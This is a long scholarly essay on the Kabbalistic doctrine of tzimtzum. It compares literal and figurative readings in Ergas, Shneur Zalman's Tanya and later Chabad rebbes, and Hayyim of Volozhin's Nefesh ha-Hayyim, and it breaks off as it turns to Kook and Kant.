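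Jewish law does seem to need a real world, as this argument claims. The argument also assumes that a figurative reader must treat the world as an illusion, which is more doubtful. Fraenkel rejects that view in Kavvanah's *Rabbi Joseph Ergas- Shomer Emunim* (2022), an interview about his translation of Ergas. He holds that creation left God unchanged and that God is present everywhere, but he calls it a "fundamental error" to conclude that the physical world is illusory. Much like Elyashiv, he reasons that the commandments apply within definite limits of space and time and could seem meaningless in an illusory world.

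Elyashiv's charge is therefore a serious objection to acosmism, the view that only God truly exists, but it does not refute every figurative reading. The other figurative readings place a real world within an unchanged God. Fraenkel concedes that this seems paradoxical to us, and a literalist may fairly ask why this paradox is easier to accept than Ricchi's.

It is less clear that Elyashiv thought God's essence had left. Fraenkel quotes Elyashiv's statement that "every Tzimtzum is exclusively in Malchut" (Malkhut, the lowest of the sefirot). Elyashiv calls the place of the first contraction the Malkhut of Ein Sof. Fraenkel concludes that everything above Malkhut, including God's essence, is as present as it was before the contraction, and that Elyashiv's view is therefore the same as the *Tanya*'s. He complains, correctly, that Naor's review ignores this point.

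The quotation is good evidence that Elyashiv confined the contraction to a single level. It doesn't show that he thought the contraction was only apparent, since something can really happen at the lowest level without affecting the higher ones. On this reading, Elyashiv agreed with Ricchi that the withdrawal was a real event but disagreed that God's essence took part in it. This would fit the passage about Malkhut, but it is hard to reconcile with his endorsement of *Yosher Levav*, where the absence of the essence protects God's honour.

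### Ergas's objections

The best-known case against the literal reading is *Shomer Emunim* ("Guardian of the Faithful") by Joseph Ergas (1685–1730). Ergas was the rabbi of Livorno, so he probably knew Ricchi's opinion at first hand. The book is a dialogue between Shealtiel, a Talmudist who doubts the value of Kabbalah, and Yehoyada, a Kabbalist who wins him over. According to Penn Libraries, Ergas's sons edited it and it appeared after his death, in 1737, though the encyclopedia entry *Ergas, Joseph ben Emanuel* gives 1736. Ergas died before *Yosher Levav* came out, so he could not reply to it.

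Ergas had several reasons to care how people read Luria. Kavvanah notes that he was defending Kabbalah against rationalist critics and had already attacked Nehemiah Hayon, who used Luria's teaching to support Sabbatian theology. Ergas also drew on Abraham Cohen de Herrera, an earlier Kabbalist who interpreted Luria through Renaissance Platonism and whom Kavvanah credits with originating the figurative reading. Herrera had argued that the more complete a cause is, the more it both transcends its effects and extends into them. On this view, a perfect cause would not need to leave its effects to transcend them.

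Ergas held that anyone who takes the contraction literally "falls into several misconceptions and contradictions of most principles of faith". Chabadpedia lists his main objections, which concern change, limit and bodily place.

God does not change, and Ergas maintained that even the act of creating makes no difference to God. But if God's essence fills a place and later does not, something about God has changed. Ricchi has no good answer. Saying that God chose to withdraw does not help, because a chosen change is still a change. He also cannot say that only the creatures changed, since the withdrawal is supposed to happen before there are any.

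A literalist might reply that only the light withdrew and that God's essence was unaffected. Ibn Tabul's distinction between the Creator's essence and Ein Sof would allow this, as would Elyashiv's passage about Malkhut. But Ricchi can't use this reply without giving up his own argument, because if the essence did not withdraw, it is still present in the filth, and the image of the king on the other side of the window no longer fits.

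Ergas objected that a circle, a line and an empty space would limit God by giving him a shape, which a mind could then grasp. Ricchi answered an objection of this kind by saying that a limit is a defect when it comes from a thing's own nature, as when a person can't lift a stone. He argued that God's limit comes from God's will and that God can cancel it at any moment, so it takes nothing away from him.

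This lets Ricchi answer part of the objection. A God who could fill the void again at any moment has lost no power, just as someone who chooses to stay in one room is no less free than someone who walks about the house. But God's essence still stops at the edge of the void while the contraction lasts, and Ergas's complaint was that it should have no edge at all.

The remaining objection is that contraction happens to bodies, and God can't rise, fall or move aside as bodies do. In Fraenkel's translation, excerpted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Excerpts from Rabbi Yosef Ergas, Shomer Emunim* (2024), Ergas cites an earlier authority who denies that God is subject to "movement, standing or other [bodily] changes".

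Literalists can answer this by saying that God's absence is real but not spatial. Vital's warning against imagining physical forms above would support them, and Ricchi could add that human intellect cannot grasp what sort of absence it is. The answer is consistent, but it makes the word "literal" much less informative. It also means that Emden's pump can only be a loose illustration. Tzadok ha-Kohen, a later Hasidic master whom Naor quotes, thought that Ricchi had failed to keep physical ideas out and accused him of "total corporealization", but also called him a great and holy man who had made an honest mistake.

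Menahem Azariah da Fano, another Italian Kabbalist, had suggested that God's will contracted and the light did not. Ergas thought the same objections applied. His discussion of divine names suggests why. He argues there that we cannot even call Ein Sof "wise", because wisdom would be something added to God's essence, and he says the same about will. By this standard, Vital's statement that a will to create arose in Ein Sof couldn't be literal either.

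Ergas also argued from Luria's own words. In a passage that Scriptural Mormonism reproduces, Luria says that Ein Sof has no form, and that people describe what is above the ten sefirot as having forms only to make it easier to relate to in human terms. Even the head and ears of Adam Kadmon, the primordial figure, are such descriptions. Ergas reasons that the circle and line in Ein Sof, which is higher still, must be analogies too.

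This is a strong argument against anyone who believes in an actual circle. It is weaker against Ricchi, because God's lack of shape does not rule out his withdrawal. Ergas tries to strengthen it by pointing out that Luria forbids discussion of Adam Kadmon's inner essence. If so, we can say even less about the essence of Ein Sof, and the circle and line must describe only how Ein Sof gives to others. But if nothing can be said about God's essence, neither Ricchi's claim that it is absent from the void nor the figurative reader's claim that it is present is justified.

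Ergas also explains what contraction is much less clearly than what it is not. He calls it a metaphor that makes the matter easier to hear, but according to Chabadpedia he does not fully explain what it stands for. One of Abraham's correspondents recalls him saying that if contraction is only a metaphor, it conveys nothing. That seems hasty, since a metaphor can describe something real. But if God is just as present after the contraction as before, a figurative reader still has to explain what happened to allow a world to exist.

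## The Chabad reading: God's presence is unchanged and hidden

In Chabad's reading, the contraction that allowed a world to exist affects only what reaches creatures and what they can perceive, and God is unchanged. The reasoning is older than Chabad and starts with the writer from whom Ergas took his figurative reading.

### Herrera's complete cause

Abraham Cohen de Herrera, born in 1570 to a family of forced converts from Spain, met Israel Sarug in Ragusa, now Dubrovnik. In *Puerta del Cielo* ("Gate of Heaven"), written in Spanish, he set out his Platonist reading of Luria, in which everything flows from one perfect source.

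Herrera starts from the premise that God depends on nothing and that no condition binds him. God must therefore be more than the maker of this world, which is what Herrera takes Luria's "withdrawal" to mean. But the same premise rules out a real absence, because if God could exist only outside the world, the world's edge would be a condition on where he could be. This leads to Herrera's rule that a more complete cause both exceeds its effects and extends further into them. The infinite therefore fills creatures and "is all that they are".

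Ricchi could reply that God stays out of the world by choice, not because anything keeps him out. To exclude this possibility, Herrera needs the premise that a better cause is more present in what it makes, which isn't true of every cause. A skilled carpenter is no more present in a chair than a clumsy one, and the chair still stands after the carpenter leaves. The premise is more plausible for a cause like a lamp, which lights a room only while it burns. Herrera's argument is therefore strongest if the world depends on God as light depends on a lamp, as Shneur Zalman tried to show it does.

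### Creation at every moment

The second part of the *Tanya*, the "Gate of Unity and Faith", opens with a command to Israel from Deuteronomy to take to heart that the Lord is God in heaven and on the earth below, and that there is no other. Shneur Zalman asks why people needed such a strong warning, since no one would have imagined a god soaking in the waters under the earth. He thinks the verse must deny something less obvious than a second god.

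He answers with the Baal Shem Tov's reading of the psalm verse "Forever, O God, Your word stands firm in the heavens". In this reading, the letters of God's words "Let there be a firmament" entered the sky when He spoke them, and they are still there. If they left even for an instant, the heavens would become "naught and absolute nothingness", as translated in *Lessons in Tanya*, a line-by-line commentary on Chabad.org.

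The same goes for a stone, although the ten utterances by which God makes the world in Genesis do not mention stones. Shneur Zalman explains that the Hebrew word for stone descends from those utterances through substitutions of letters, using the 231 unordered pairs of the 22 Hebrew letters, which Kabbalists call "gates". The utterances are too powerful for a single stone, so each substitution weakens their power until the stone can receive it.

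In the next chapter, he explains why things need this constant support. According to Israel National News' *Chapter 2, class 1*, he is answering people who deny providence and miracles. They mistakenly think of God as a craftsman whose product keeps its shape after he leaves, but a craftsman only reshapes existing material. Shneur Zalman's counterexample, in the Steinsaltz Center edition, is the splitting of the Red Sea. A wind held the water upright, and if it had stopped for an instant, the water would have run down again, because water does not naturally stand upright as a stone wall does. If even this needed constant action, he reasons, making something from nothing must need it all the more.

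The argument treats existence as unnatural to a creature, just as standing upright is unnatural to water. Someone who thinks that things go on existing until something destroys them will not accept this. Shneur Zalman observes that God created water's tendency to flow, and he could say the same about a tendency to go on existing. That would make continued existence a gift from God, but it would not show that God has to renew it at every moment.

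Continuous creation would not refute Ricchi by itself either, since a God outside the world could renew it from there, much as a projector keeps a picture on a screen. Menachem Mendel Schneerson (1902–1994), the Lubavitcher Rebbe, addresses this in a talk included in *Lessons in Tanya*, where he says that the Baal Shem Tov's teaching was also new in placing the creative words inside created things. Chabad needs this addition because the world's constant dependence on God does not by itself show that he is always present in it.

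### A ray inside the sun

Shneur Zalman compares a creature to sunlight. In the sky and on the earth, we see light and can properly say that it exists, because the sun itself is not there. If the light shines so far from the sun, it must also be present inside it. But nobody would count it as a separate thing there, because nothing but the sun is present.

Creatures are like the light inside the sun, because the power that makes them never leaves them. In *Chapter 3* of the same commentary, Shneur Zalman says that a creature is "absolute naught and nothingness" in relation to this power. If we could see the spiritual power in a thing, we would not see its material body at all. He insists that the light is in the sun but also calls it nonexistent there, and his readers disagree about which statement to stress.

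Shneur Zalman admits that the comparison is imperfect. Sunlight looks like a separate thing on earth because the sun is far away, but creatures are never away from their source, which leaves the question of why they don't vanish into it. He has to explain why anything seems to be other than God when God has not gone anywhere. This is nearly the reverse of Emden's problem, which was how there could be a world unless God made way for it. According to the Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture, contraction on this view explains how people came to believe that a world exists apart from God, rather than how such a world could exist.

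### The two names

A psalm that calls God "a sun and a shield" uses two divine names, *Havayah* and *Elohim*. Havayah is a respectful substitute for the four-letter name of God, which Shneur Zalman connects with the Hebrew for bringing into being. Elohim, the ordinary Hebrew word for God, stands for the power of restraint. The Talmud speaks of a sheath that God will one day remove from the sun, and Shneur Zalman says Elohim is such a sheath for Havayah. The light of Havayah creates everything, and Elohim hides it from creatures so that they can feel that they exist.

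In *Chapter 6*, he adds that the letters of *Elohim* have the same numerical value, 86, as those of *ha-teva*, "nature". The regularity of nature hides God, since people soon stop wondering at what happens every day. Restraint is also a form of kindness, because without it no creatures would exist to receive kindness.

The sheath hides nothing from God, because his powers are one with him. The commentary on chapter 4 in *Lessons in Tanya* states that "no entity can conceal itself from itself", and gives an example from Jewish law. A man cannot meet the requirement to cover his head by putting his hand on it, because both belong to the same person. So for God, creatures are still like rays inside the sun. Only the creatures think they are separate, though it is unclear who could be mistaken if nothing besides God exists.

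Shneur Zalman also rejects the common comparison of God to a soul in the body of the world. A soul gives life to a body but does not make it. The body comes from the parents and grows by eating and drinking, so it has its own existence, even if it is subordinate to the soul. But the world has no source apart from God. This solves the puzzle about the phrase *ein od*, "there is no other", in Deuteronomy. The word *od* can refer to something secondary, and in Shneur Zalman's view the world does not have even that status beside God.

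### A king needs strangers

Shneur Zalman writes in chapter 7 that God hides because "there is no king without a nation". He connects the Hebrew word for "nation" with a word for coals whose fire has dimmed. A king does not reign over his own children, who are part of him, or over nobles alone, who are too close to him. He needs subjects who are distant from him and submit to him anyway. Malkhut, the lowest sefirah, makes this possible by hiding the infinite light, and it also brings space and time into being.

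Vital also said that nobody is a lord without servants, but in his account God makes room for them. Shneur Zalman's parable works only if the subjects are not simply mistaken in thinking they are separate from God. Otherwise, God would seem to be reigning over his own children after all. Shneur Zalman does say here that the world is "a completely independent and separate entity", which is hard to reconcile with calling it nothing.

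He tries to reconcile these statements by distinguishing two kinds of unity, which he finds in the first two lines of the Shema, the daily declaration that God is one. In the higher unity, Malkhut is still within its source, and space and time have no existence of their own. In the lower unity, creatures feel that they exist, although God's essence fills the earth "temporally and spatially". In his view, God is as alone now as he was before he created the world, so this reading avoids Ergas's objection that a God who withdrew must have changed.

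### The argument from knowledge

Shneur Zalman then criticises certain unnamed scholars for taking the contraction literally. He objects that this attributes bodily events to God, and he also argues against them from their own belief that God knows every creature.

When a person learns something, knowledge is added to their mind. Nothing can be added to God, because he would then have parts and undergo change. God must therefore know creatures by knowing himself. Shneur Zalman takes this from the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who said that God is the knower, the known and the knowledge itself. If God's knowledge is God, and it extends to the smallest worm in the sea, then God must be there too.

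The last step is doubtful. If God knows the worm by knowing himself, he doesn't have to be where the worm is, and Ricchi could say that God knows the world from outside, as its cause. Shneur Zalman can reply, since he also holds that God's knowledge of a creature is the power that keeps it in existence. But this reply depends on the claim that the creative power is inside the creature, which a literalist need not accept. *Lessons in Tanya* explains that, according to Kabbalah, Maimonides's formula applies only once the infinite light has contracted into the highest of the four worlds, so it is not clear that the formula shows where God's essence is.

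He has a stronger answer to Ricchi's worry about filth. A soul suffers when its body is beaten or cold, because the body has a hold on it. God fills the worlds, but they have no hold on him, so the change from day to night or summer to winter does not affect him. By the same reasoning, dirt would not affect God either.

### Only the light, and only its lowest level

If God's essence is still everywhere, something else must have contracted. In his letter on the four approaches to tzimtzum, Schneerson asks whether the contraction was a withdrawal or a concealment, and whether it affected the source of the light or only the light. He says that for Chabad, the contraction was a concealment and affected only the light.

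Tzimtzum affected only part of the light. Shneur Zalman distinguishes the light that "fills all worlds" from the light that "encompasses all worlds". The light that fills a creature is limited to what that creature can receive, and a stone receives so little that it shows no life. The encompassing light remains undiminished, and a *Tanya* lesson from Israel National News describes the light inside creatures as "utterly insignificant" beside it. Despite its name, the encompassing light is not outside the world. It encompasses things as thought does, but a person who thinks of a table encompasses only an image of it, whereas God's thought encompasses the actual table and gives it existence.

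So contraction limits the divine light as well as hiding it. Shneur Zalman says that without contraction, the divine speech could have made unlimited worlds that lasted forever, and this finite one would not have existed. Chabadpedia explains that if the worlds had come down from the infinite light by cause and effect alone, they would have been infinite too. But the Yeshivat Har Etzion lecture says that restraint only conceals the light from creatures' awareness and does not regulate how much they receive. That reading fits chapter 6 better than chapter 7. If contraction also limits the light, a stone's smallness is not just an error in our perception.

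Chabad explains this with a parable about a teacher who understands a subject far better than his pupil could. If he explained everything as he understands it, the pupil would learn nothing, so the teacher has to put his own understanding aside. Brawer's *Samach Vav*, a course on a work by Shalom DovBer, the fifth leader of Chabad, divides this into three contractions. The teacher finds an idea within his own knowledge that would suit the pupil, simplifies it to the pupil's level, and condenses it into words the pupil can understand.

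The teacher forgets nothing. Inside Chassidus' *Class Twenty One* adds that this is ultimately not a contraction even for the pupil, because the teacher chooses his words so that the pupil can later work back from them. After forty years, the pupil may understand the subject as the teacher does.

The parable shows how someone can give by holding back without losing anything. It also explains why a contraction might be temporary from the creature's point of view. But holding back knowledge does not create the pupil, who already exists when the lesson begins. He is also a different person from his teacher, so the parable assumes the kind of separateness that Shneur Zalman says creatures only appear to have.

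### Taking it to heart

The verse in Deuteronomy is a command, and Shneur Zalman expects his readers to carry it out by thinking about God's unity until they no longer see the world as independent. His son and successor DovBer (1773–1827) wrote a guide to this practice, called *hitbonenut*, or contemplation. In Neirot's *Shaar HaYichud The Gate of Unity English Only* (2024), he describes it as "gazing strongly into the depths of a concept" for long periods, until one understands all its details. He contrasts this with quick study, which he likens to looking at an object without examining what it is.

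This kind of thinking does not remove the concealment. Schneerson says that even an intelligent person who knows about the concealment can't see through it, because having a body gets in the way. Not everyone has to reach the same level. According to the notes in *Lessons in Tanya*, everyone can reach the lower unity, but only a few exceptional people attain the higher one.

The believer also has to act. According to *Publishers Foreword*, an introduction to a Chabad text, God wanted people to draw the infinite light back down into the world by studying Torah and serving him. Shneur Zalman gave charity a special place in this, because he thought people come close to God by showing compassion to those who have nothing.

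### Did Shneur Zalman think the world was real?

Eli Rubin, a Chabad Hasid with a doctorate from University College London, traces the doctrine of tzimtzum through all seven Chabad leaders, or rebbes, in *Kabbalah and the Rupture of Modernity* (2025). The book's second part addresses a dispute about the first rebbe, Shneur Zalman. Rivka Schatz-Uffenheimer and, more forcefully, Rachel Elior had interpreted early Chabad as a form of acosmism, the view that the world is not real. Rubin concludes that Shneur Zalman "believed the world to be real".

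Reiser (2026), in *Eli Rubin, Kabbalah and the Rupture of Modernity*, summarises his view that the world is "like naught" but not "naught literally". It depends completely on God but is not an illusion. Reiser agrees, but notes that Yoram Jacobson had already made much of the case in Hebrew.

Berman (2025), in *Kabbalah and the Rupture of Modernity*, quotes Rubin's admission that "only a few texts" state this conclusion explicitly. Some people close to Hasidism have understood contraction the other way. Berman cites Hillel Zeitlin, a Hasid turned writer, who in 1910 called it an "act of cosmic illusion".

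The *Tanya* gives some support to both sides. In chapter 6, Shneur Zalman quotes an Aramaic saying that everything before God counts *as* nothing, but his wording also includes *mamash*, "actually". Elsewhere he calls the earth "naught and utter nothingness" without "as", though he adds that this is in relation to God. Rubin's interpretation seems better, since the ray really is in the sun and the king really does need strangers. Shneur Zalman denies that the world exists independently, which is different from denying that it exists. But Elior's reading is understandable, because he so often says that things only "appear" separate.

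Tworek, in *Rethinking Chabad Historiography*, questions whether there is a single Chabad position. The rebbes made many of their theological statements in sermons on the weekly Torah portion or in letters about current events, and these were not always consistent. Even the *Tanya*, probably the most systematic Chabad work, was a substitute for personal guidance in serving God. Tworek criticises a common approach to Hasidism, not only Rubin's, but the criticism counts against Rubin's claim that a systematic reading gives an "unequivocal" answer.

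### How later rebbes changed the doctrine

In Rubin's history, contraction becomes less and less like a veil. In *Divinity and History in the World of Chabad*, Kopel interprets each rebbe's understanding of it. For Shneur Zalman, it was an act of love that made God both distant and near. The third rebbe, an earlier Menachem Mendel Schneersohn (1789–1866), thought that the infinite light itself obscured God's "essential language". By hiding the light, contraction allowed God to express what would otherwise have remained unsaid.

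Shmuel Schneersohn (1834–1882), the fourth rebbe, gave the material world a higher status. He taught that a trace of what existed before the contraction survives it, so finite matter is continuous with God's infinite being. He also identified contraction with God's will for the commandments, which connects the infinite to particular human acts.

Rubin believes that this teaching contributed to a split in 1866, when many Hasidim followed Shmuel's older brother Yehudah Leib to a rival court in Kopust. Yehudah Leib apparently wanted to rise above the physical world rather than find God's infinity in it. Kopel accepts that the disagreement may have played a part, but he thinks the evidence is too thin to justify Rubin's confidence. It is mostly a sermon, Yehudah Leib's apparent views and a letter of encouragement from the brothers' father. Kopel adds that every new rebbe was the son or son-in-law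 of the previous one, so family clearly mattered.

Shalom DovBer (1860–1920) again treated contraction as a real break, but one that allows people to draw from God's essence a light greater than the one that filled everything at the beginning. His son Yosef Yitzchak (1880–1950), who led the movement through Soviet persecution, saw contraction as the darkness of exile before the messianic dawn. He thought its purpose was for each person to remove the concealment through study and the commandments.

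The seventh rebbe, Schneerson, went furthest. He saw something in contraction that was contrary to God's original will that light should shine, and he traced the possibility of sin to it. He held that human beings can transform it, which Rubin summarizes as humanity rescuing God. According to Reiser, Schneerson also used quantum physics to make room for the literal reading as a truth belonging to a "lower world".

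This is surprising in a school whose founder prayed that God would forgive the literalists. Schneerson probably still disagreed with Ricchi about God's essence, since he says in the talk on the *Tanya* that the essence is in the same place as each creature. He seems to concede only that God's absence is a fact about the world as creatures live in it, not just an error they make.

In Rubin's account, the earlier rebbes seem to lead up to the seventh. Tworek warns that many histories of Chabad read this way because they start from the movement as it is today. Still, these changes suggest that Shneur Zalman's successors were not content to treat the finite world as nothing.

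### What is left for the commandments?

Elyashiv had asked why anyone should be punished for a sin that is only an illusion. Schneerson raises a similar objection himself, in another talk printed in *Lessons in Tanya*. A commandment is supposed to bring holiness into a physical thing, as when a scribe uses parchment to make tefillin, the small boxes of scriptural passages worn in prayer. But if the parchment was already nothing but God, the scribe has changed nothing. The laws about exchanging a cow for a donkey would also seem pointless if "there is no cow and no donkey".

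Schneerson denies that the commandments deal only with how things look to us, because he believes the Torah deals with the truth. He admits that a literalist does not have this problem, since parchment would be ordinary if God had withdrawn.

His solution comes from the end of chapter 4, where Shneur Zalman calls the contractions "vessels". A vessel is a thing in itself, not just a lack of light. Schneerson compares it to coloured glass. Sunlight that passes through red glass acts as red light, though the light itself has not changed. In the same way, the contraction does not alter God's light or hide anything from God. But it is real for creatures, and the creatures that come from it are real too. The parchment therefore exists and can become holy. Even Moses perceived God's kindness and restraint only through lower powers, so there was a world for him too, and he had to keep the commandments.

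This is a better answer than saying the world is a dream, but red glass is something other than light, and Shneur Zalman had said there is nothing other than God. Schneerson replies that God's power to reveal and his power to restrain have the same root, so the glass is not foreign to the light. One can then ask again whether the parchment is anything but God. Schneerson holds that each creature has its own limited life and is also bound up with God's essence, and that these opposites exist together.

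It is also uncertain whether Shneur Zalman had this answer in mind. The passage about vessels opens with a bracket that the first edition of the *Tanya* does not close in chapter 4. Schneerson argues that it should close at the end of chapter 5, which would make everything in between part of a reply to objections like this one. But in his notes on the text, he closes it at the end of chapter 4.

The parable of the king gives a simpler answer that does not depend on the bracket. A law can bind subjects who feel separate from their king, whether or not they really are. But the commandments would then govern how creatures experience the world, whereas Schneerson wanted them to change the parchment itself.

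## Hayyim of Volozhin: God's side and our side

Hayyim of Volozhin agreed with Shneur Zalman that creation changed nothing for God, but he based the commandments entirely on the world as creatures experience it. He was the Vilna Gaon's leading pupil and headed a famous academy in Volozhin. His account of contraction is in the third part, or "gate", of *Nefesh ha-Hayyim* ("Soul of Life"). Fraenkel reports that Hayyim, on his deathbed in 1821, told his son to publish the book as a matter of urgency, and it appeared in 1824.

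### The shelf and the jar

The third gate begins with the rabbis' name for God, "the Place". Hayyim first gives the usual explanation, that God holds up the world as a place holds up whatever rests on it. He then finds fault with the comparison. A jar on a shelf exists in its own right, and the shelf only keeps it from falling and breaking, whereas the worlds would cease to exist if God stopped willing them for a moment.

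Hayyim thinks the rabbis used an image as weak as a jar on a shelf because no created mind can grasp that things are nothing in themselves and receive their existence from God at every moment. In the Seforim Library translation, he explains that the image at least points toward this truth, since a jar with nowhere to stand might as well not exist. A shelf can also hold very different jars without changing. Like Shneur Zalman, he finds the comparison of God to a soul inadequate.

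Hayyim's sources seemed to contradict each other about how God is present. According to one saying, God fills all the worlds uniformly. But Vital wrote in *Etz Hayyim* that Ein Sof is in contact only with the world of emanation, the highest of the four. The rabbis also counted ten degrees of holiness among places in the land of Israel, and if God fills every place alike, it is hard to see how one could be holier than another.

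Hayyim answers that these statements describe two sides. From God's side (*mi-tzido*), God fills every world, place and creature equally. Before the morning prayers, Jews say that God is the same after the world's creation as before it, and Hayyim takes this literally. In Sefaria's translation, God is "still now just as He was before the creation", even in the space where the worlds now stand. From our side (*mi-tzidenu*), there are higher and lower worlds, and pure and impure places.

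God's names and attributes in the Bible belong to our side too, because they describe how he deals with creatures. Hayyim finds both sides in the common title "the Holy One, blessed be He". "Holy" means separate and describes God in himself, who is above all division and change. "Blessed" refers to increase, which only creatures need.

### What the contraction and the line stand for

Hayyim then applies the two sides to Luria's story. He argues that *tzimtzum* here means concealment, citing rabbinic passages in which a woman "contracts" her face by covering it. On this reading, God hid the light of his essence from creatures but did not withdraw it, and the void is where he seems to be missing.

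But if God were hidden from us equally everywhere, no place would be higher or lower than any other, even for us. In Hayyim's view, Luria also spoke of a line to represent the differences we perceive, since more of God's light shows in the higher worlds and less in the lower ones. At the very bottom, among the powers of impurity, we can detect none. Hayyim takes the gap that Vital described below the end of the line to represent this.

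Hayyim explains more fully than Ergas what contraction is a metaphor for. The circle represents what is hidden, and the line represents the different degrees to which it shows. But both now concern what creatures perceive, so the account depends on there being creatures to perceive anything.

### The filthy alley

Hayyim's main example is a filthy alley, where Jewish law forbids prayer and even silent thought about Torah, although a Jew is required to speak and think about Torah in a clean place.

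From God's side, the alley is as full of God as the Temple was. The dirt does not affect God, whom Hayyim compares to the soul, which spreads through all of a person's limbs, including those "full of dirt, filth, and pollution", and stays pure. Hayyim therefore doesn't need Ricchi's analogy of a king who looks at the filth through a window. From our side, the alley is foul and really different from a synagogue, and nobody may pray there.

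For Hayyim, only our side is binding. In the translation in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Theological Dispute with Practical Implications*, he writes that all our obligations are built on this perspective, "a law that cannot be breached". He worries that someone might reason that because everything is God, the alley is as holy as anywhere else and he may study there. Hayyim agrees that everything is God but denies that this permits study in the alley.

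He can do so consistently. From God's side there is no difference between the alley and the synagogue, but there is also none between permitted and forbidden, or between the student and his book. Nobody can derive permission to study in an alley from that side, because permission depends on a distinction that disappears there. The student has combined one fact from God's side with an alley, a book and a wish to study, which all come from ours.

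The same reasoning answers the literalists' appeal to these laws. If the laws describe only our side, they prove nothing about where God is.

According to the Talmud, anyone who thinks about Torah in filthy alleys has despised God's word and will be "cut off". Michael Abraham, in *God and the World*, finds this puzzling, since the act does not ordinarily carry such a penalty in Jewish law. He suggests that for Hayyim the penalty is for the belief behind the act, that differences between places don't matter because everything is divine. This fits the passage, where Hayyim describes someone who takes his studies into the alley only after convincing himself that all is God.

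### "Filling" and "surrounding"

The *Zohar* describes God as both filling and surrounding all worlds. In Chabad's usage, a limited life-force fills each creature and the infinite light surrounds the world, "even though it actually pervades" it (*Tanya*, in Israel National News).

Hayyim reverses this. For him, "filling" describes God's side, where the infinite essence is in everything equally. "Surrounding" describes our side, where we see a world that seems to exist by itself and think of God as above or around it.

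Hayyim and Shneur Zalman can therefore sound further apart than they are. Hayyim's claim that God fills all worlds means nearly the same as Shneur Zalman's claim that the infinite light surrounds them. Both describe an undiminished presence that creatures can't perceive. The difference in vocabulary still matters because each connects "filling" with a different kind of religious life. For Shneur Zalman, it refers to the life-force that a Hasid can look for in his bread, while for Hayyim it refers to God's side, which he tells people not to dwell on.

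Abraham explains "surrounding" as meaning that, from our side, God stands at a distance and has in effect withdrawn. This reading is probably too strong, because Hayyim also says that from our side God is hidden inside each thing and keeps it alive, as a soul is hidden in a body. People can't see the soul but can infer it. So even our side is not a place without God, whereas Ricchi's void is a place without God's essence.

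### Warming oneself at the embers

The rabbis compared their own words to embers, which can warm people who sit near them and burn those who come too close. Hayyim applies this comparison to God's side. He says that people are not allowed to try to work out how God fills everything equally, and that no creature can understand it. Moses sought this understanding when he asked to see God's glory, and God refused him. Even the angels ask where the place of that glory is.

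The prohibition is more about conduct. Someone who reflects all day that differences between places and things vanish before God may begin to act as if they had vanished. Some early Hasidic teaching shows why this seemed a real danger. Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes Yaakov Yosef of Polnoye, a close student of the Baal Shem Tov, who wrote that since God is in everything, a perfect man can unite the upper worlds through eating, drinking or doing business. He also passed on a teaching that when righteous people do such things with the right intention, God may prefer these acts to the commandments. Neither teaching permits anyone to break the law, but both make it less clear why the law should be the main way to serve God.

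Hayyim admits that he would have preferred to say nothing about God's side, which would have been more consistent. Earlier authorities such as Eleazar of Worms, a medieval German pietist, had only hinted at it. But by Hayyim's time, he says, even fools were repeating that everything is complete divinity, and boys were organizing their lives around the idea. He decided that he had to explain the idea in order to say what does not follow from it. According to Fraenkel, he was warning people on the edges of Hasidism, not its leaders, some of whom gave similar warnings. Abraham thinks the remark about fools is aimed directly at Hasidism. Hayyim names nobody, so the passage fits both views.

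Hayyim does allow some limited thought about God's side. A person constantly occupied with Torah and the commandments may know in general that God fills everything, and may call this to mind at certain times. In prayer, he directs his heart to "the Place". At the word "one" in the first verse of the Shema, he should think of God as the only being, just as before creation. The next line, which blesses the name of God's kingdom, returns his attention to a world that exists and needs blessing. Hayyim thinks this is one reason for saying the line, since it keeps the worshipper from going on to ask how the unity is possible.

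The thought that God fills every place can also keep someone from sinning in secret, because it leaves nowhere to hide from him. Hayyim connects the Hebrew word for desecrating God's name with the word for a void. Someone who sins where nobody can see acts as though the place where he stands were empty of God, but in this passage that vacated space exists only in the sinner's imagination.

God's side can therefore influence conduct, but only by making a person more careful about the law, because the fear of sin requires only the thought that God is present. That thought is also true, in its own way, from our side. The student in the alley relies on the further thought that the alley is no different from anywhere else.

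Hayyim supports his position with the same verse in Deuteronomy that Shneur Zalman read as a command to contemplate God's unity. He stresses the words "in your heart" and says they mean a general awareness that does not inquire into details. DovBer's long contemplation is close to what Hayyim forbade.

### Ross's comparison

Ross believes that both camps worked with three levels. The first is everything there is, which nobody can describe. Even the word "God" is inadequate because it implies a contrast with something else. The second is God's relation to the world as creatures imagine God sees it, and the third is that relation as they see it themselves. She finds that the camps agreed, with a few reservations, about the first two levels, holding that for God there is no reality besides God. They disagreed about the third, and therefore about how to live.

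In her account, Shneur Zalman thought that the ray of light that sustains the world differs in essence from the unity it comes from. None of that unity reaches us as it is, so for him the highest aim is to break through our sense of separateness and draw the unity down into the world. Hayyim thought the light appears in descending grades only because of how we perceive it. In his view, a person should serve God in the world as it appears, trusting that study and practice strengthen the connection between the world's lowest point and its infinite source.

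Surprisingly, Hayyim tells people not to try to see past the difference, even though he locates it in our perception, while Shneur Zalman thinks the concealment goes deeper and wants people to break through it. Ross's explanation is that for Shneur Zalman nothing of the unity comes through, so people have to seek it out. For Hayyim, the chain from the source to this world is unbroken, so they can act through it from where they are.

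The evidence for agreement on the first two levels is good. Abraham, who sides with Hayyim's camp, says one needs a microscope to tell some of its formulations from the *Tanya*'s. According to Avivi, Mordechai Teitelbaum claimed in 1913 that Hayyim had adopted the *Tanya*'s approach to contraction almost completely, along with its wording. If so, Hayyim may have broken with his own teacher. Schneerson thought he did, but also saw a difference between Hayyim and Chabad. In the letter on four approaches that Abraham discusses, Schneerson classes Hayyim as a figurative reader for whom the concealment extends to the source of the light, whereas Chabad limits it to the light. This difference is probably one of the reservations that Ross's summary needs.

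### Kook, Kant and Dessler

Abraham Isaac Kook (1865–1935), the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine, compared the two sides to a distinction drawn by the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Granot, in *Appendices to the Discussion of Letter 44, Section E (2)*, introduces the problem with everyday examples. The computer screen we see and the clothes we feel are not quite as we perceive them, though we assume they are. Kant distinguished things as they appear to us (phenomena) from things as they are in themselves (noumena). He held that space and time belong to the way we perceive and not to things in themselves.

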